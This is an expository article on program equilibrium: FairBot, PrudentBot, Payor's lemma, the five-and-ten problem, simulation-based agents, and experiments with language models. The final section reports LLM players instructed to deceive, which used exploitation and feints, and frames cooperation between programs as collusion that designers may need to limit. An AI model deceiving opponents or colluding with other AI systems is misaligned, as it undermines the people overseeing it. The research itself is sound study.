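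Other pairings are still open, because some programs cooperate only when their own search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot can find this out only by proving, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of at most k characters fails. Sometimes no proof of that length exists:

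```
AntiBot(k), playing its copy:
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "AntiBot(k) defects against its copy": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If "AntiBot(k) defects against its copy" had a proof of k characters or fewer, AntiBot(k) would cooperate and the system would have proved a false statement. A sound system therefore has no proof that short, so AntiBot(k) defects. The statement is then true, but its shortest proof has more than k characters.

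Whether FairBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits within the length limit is connected to an open problem in logic about the length of the shortest proof that the system contains no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know that this length grows at least as fast as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot finds its proof, about n symbols are enough. The same problem affects PrudentBot. Without a length limit, PrudentBot could use a stronger system to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that has the same limit for both of its tests, but they can't say whether it cooperates with FairBot or even with a copy of itself.

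### Payor's lemma

Agents can also reach cooperation with a simpler theorem. James Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. As before, the box means "PA proves". The proof has five lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
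5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

This proof needs no sentence that refers to itself. It also doesn't use D3, the rule that if a statement has a proof, then we can prove that such a proof exists. Critch had to use E(n) to bound the length of that second proof.

To apply the lemma, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each member cooperate if PA proves □x → x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The members' programs guarantee the lemma's assumption, that everyone cooperates if PA proves this statement. The lemma then implies that everyone cooperates, whatever the size of the group. A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes the idea behind the lemma as looking at what the opponent is thinking, while assuming that whenever the opponent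 checks on you, the answer is yes.

These agents are no easier to exploit than FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it proves x, so such an agent never cooperates with a defector as long as PA proves only true statements about programs. The lemma allows a shorter proof, which matters when proof length is limited.

Some researchers also hope that Payor's lemma will work for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why Löb's theorem doesn't. Under the theorem, an agent that would trust a proof of x already has one, but an agent that reasons with probabilities may think it is very probably right about x while giving x a low probability. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility.

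*Comparing Payor & Löb* also calls cooperation by Löb's theorem very fragile, because it can depend on which proof system each agent uses. This overstates the problem for FairBots, which need only a common core of logic, but is accurate for PrudentBot, which defects against its own copy if it uses PA for both tests.

### When a true sentence misleads

The mechanism by which FairBot's search brings about a good outcome can also produce a bad one. Critch and colleagues describe an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer.

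Duclaux and colleagues proved that answer wrong. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended by one line to prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects against every opponent once its proof-search limit is large enough. When DIMCID plays FairBot, each gets 0 instead of 2.

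The five-and-ten problem is the same mistake without an opponent. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it gets whatever it takes. Here is its program:

```
search for a proof, of at most k characters, of a sentence of the form
    "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y", where x > y
if the search finds one: take 5
otherwise: take 10
```

Let S be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0".

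1. Suppose S has a proof of at most k characters. Then the search succeeds, and the agent takes 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. PA can carry out lines 1 to 3 from the text of the program and the rules of the game. So PA proves "if S has a proof of at most k characters, then S".
5. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S has such a proof if k is large.
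6. The agent finds a proof and takes 5.

S is true because the agent takes 5, so PA has proved nothing false. The mistake is in the program, which treats "if I take 10 I get 0" as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took 10.

A limit on proof length does not necessarily protect the agent, because Critch's theorem extends Löb's theorem to proof searches with large enough limits. One comment on *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* argues that Löb's theorem can't apply to a system that finds only proofs of up to a million characters, and another refers to Critch's work in reply. However, a million characters may be below the threshold at which Critch's theorem applies.

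*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the agent could never take 10, because it is built to search for one particular sentence and to act only if it finds that sentence. This is a good objection to some versions of the problem, but the agent above does take 10 if its search fails. It is still biased, because it ignores proofs that 10 is better.

A natural fix is to have the agent act on the first proof it finds in favour of either note. The proof of S then no longer guarantees that the agent takes the 5, because another proof may come first. In this simple game, the agent can prove in a few lines that taking the 10 gives it 10, so it will probably find that proof early. But a comment on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* warns that a misleading proof is more likely to come first in a more complicated world.

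*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses another repair, which is to withhold the agent's own program from the proof system. PA then cannot derive line 1. The objection is that this separates the agent's decision from the rest of the world. That is a serious loss in a game between programs, because the proof that two FairBots cooperate uses the source code of both.

A commenter there prefers a different rule: for each note, the agent finds the highest minimum payoff it can prove, then takes the note with the higher guarantee. If such an agent could prove that it won't take 5, it could also prove "if I take 5, I get at least a million", which would make it take 5. A sound system therefore contains no proof that the agent won't take 5, so this kind of misleading guarantee doesn't arise. But this means the agent can't predict its own choice, which makes it hard to plan ahead. It may also still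 take 5 if the proof that taking 10 gives 10 is too long to find.

The problem affects programs that compare alternatives. A controller that only has to prove "if I send this command, the tank stays safe" before sending the command avoids the problem, because sending the command makes the "if" clause true.

### Running the opponent instead

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. If two programs simply simulate each other, however, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) avoids this by sometimes cooperating without looking:

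```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent against this program, and do what it does
```

When two copies meet, they form a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain ends it with probability ε. The chance that the chain continues beyond n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

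The average length of the chain is 1/ε. For ε = 0.05 that is 20 programs, counting the one that is playing and the 19 simulations below it. About 0.6 percent of chains have more than 100 programs.

The drawback is that the agent cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time, so unlike FairBot it is slightly exploitable. But a player who switches to DefectBot averages only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 instead of 2. A program that defects with probability q averages 2 − 1.85q, so neither player gains by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium.

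Chance also weakens the argument against predicting `Contrary`, the program that runs a copy of its opponent and does the opposite. The copy and the original now make independent random choices, so `Contrary` can't reliably do the opposite of the original. With ε = 0.05, the grounded agent cooperates with `Contrary` about 51 percent of the time, and the match still ends.

Cooper and colleagues describe Oesterheld's programs as playing a simulated repeated game. With probability ε, a program acts as if it is in the first round. Otherwise, it responds to the simulated opponent's action as if it had been played in the previous round. Copying that action corresponds to tit for tat, and other responses give other programs.

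The method breaks down with three players, because each program then has two others to simulate. With ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. If a program always simulates both opponents or neither, the probability that the process ever ends is only 1 in 19. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalise the method by giving the programs a shared source of randomness. If all simulations at the same depth read the same random number, they stop together. Simulation can then support the range of outcomes that Tennenholtz proved possible for programs that compare texts, including some that it cannot support without shared randomness.

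For two players, simulation is the more practical choice. It needs no proof system, and it works on opponents whose code is too complex to analyse, as long as they halt. FairBot is better where even a small chance of exploitation is unacceptable.

### Language models that read and write the programs

People tried such games before language models could play them. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. A second tournament in 2014 gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent.

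Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such code. They asked each model whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 87.6 percent of cases. It was still right in 84.2 percent when they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying on names such as "TitForTat". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral Small, from 40.2 to 79.7 percent.

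These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a verifier that is wrong about one program in eight is neither sound nor complete. The researchers got the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, which is exact for programs that make no random choices.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs, first describing each strategy in words and then writing it in Python. Each match had ten rounds of programming, and before each new round a player could read its opponent's last program and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and on a game about collecting coins. The players told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and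 were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

This procedure involved no formal proof. The programs parsed each other's code and adapted to it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention formal verification as a possible advantage of submitted code.

Duclaux and colleagues did use formal proof, but they used language models to do the mathematics, not as players. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, and Lean's kernel checked every theorem. People still have to check the ten definitions that the results depend on.

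Duclaux and colleagues used the proved outcomes to simulate populations of eight simple programs in which the more successful programs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation when they assumed that FairBot doesn't find its proof in the matches whose outcomes remain unproved, and 95.9 percent did when they assumed that it does.

Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only partial information about which program it was facing. In one series, a program cooperated if it assigned a probability of at least 80 percent to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Every population ended in defection when the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent, and every population cooperated fully at 48 percent. Because they treat this cooperation as collusion, they conclude that designers should control what AI systems can learn about one another. The sharp threshold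 was found with eight small programs, and nobody has shown that language models have one.
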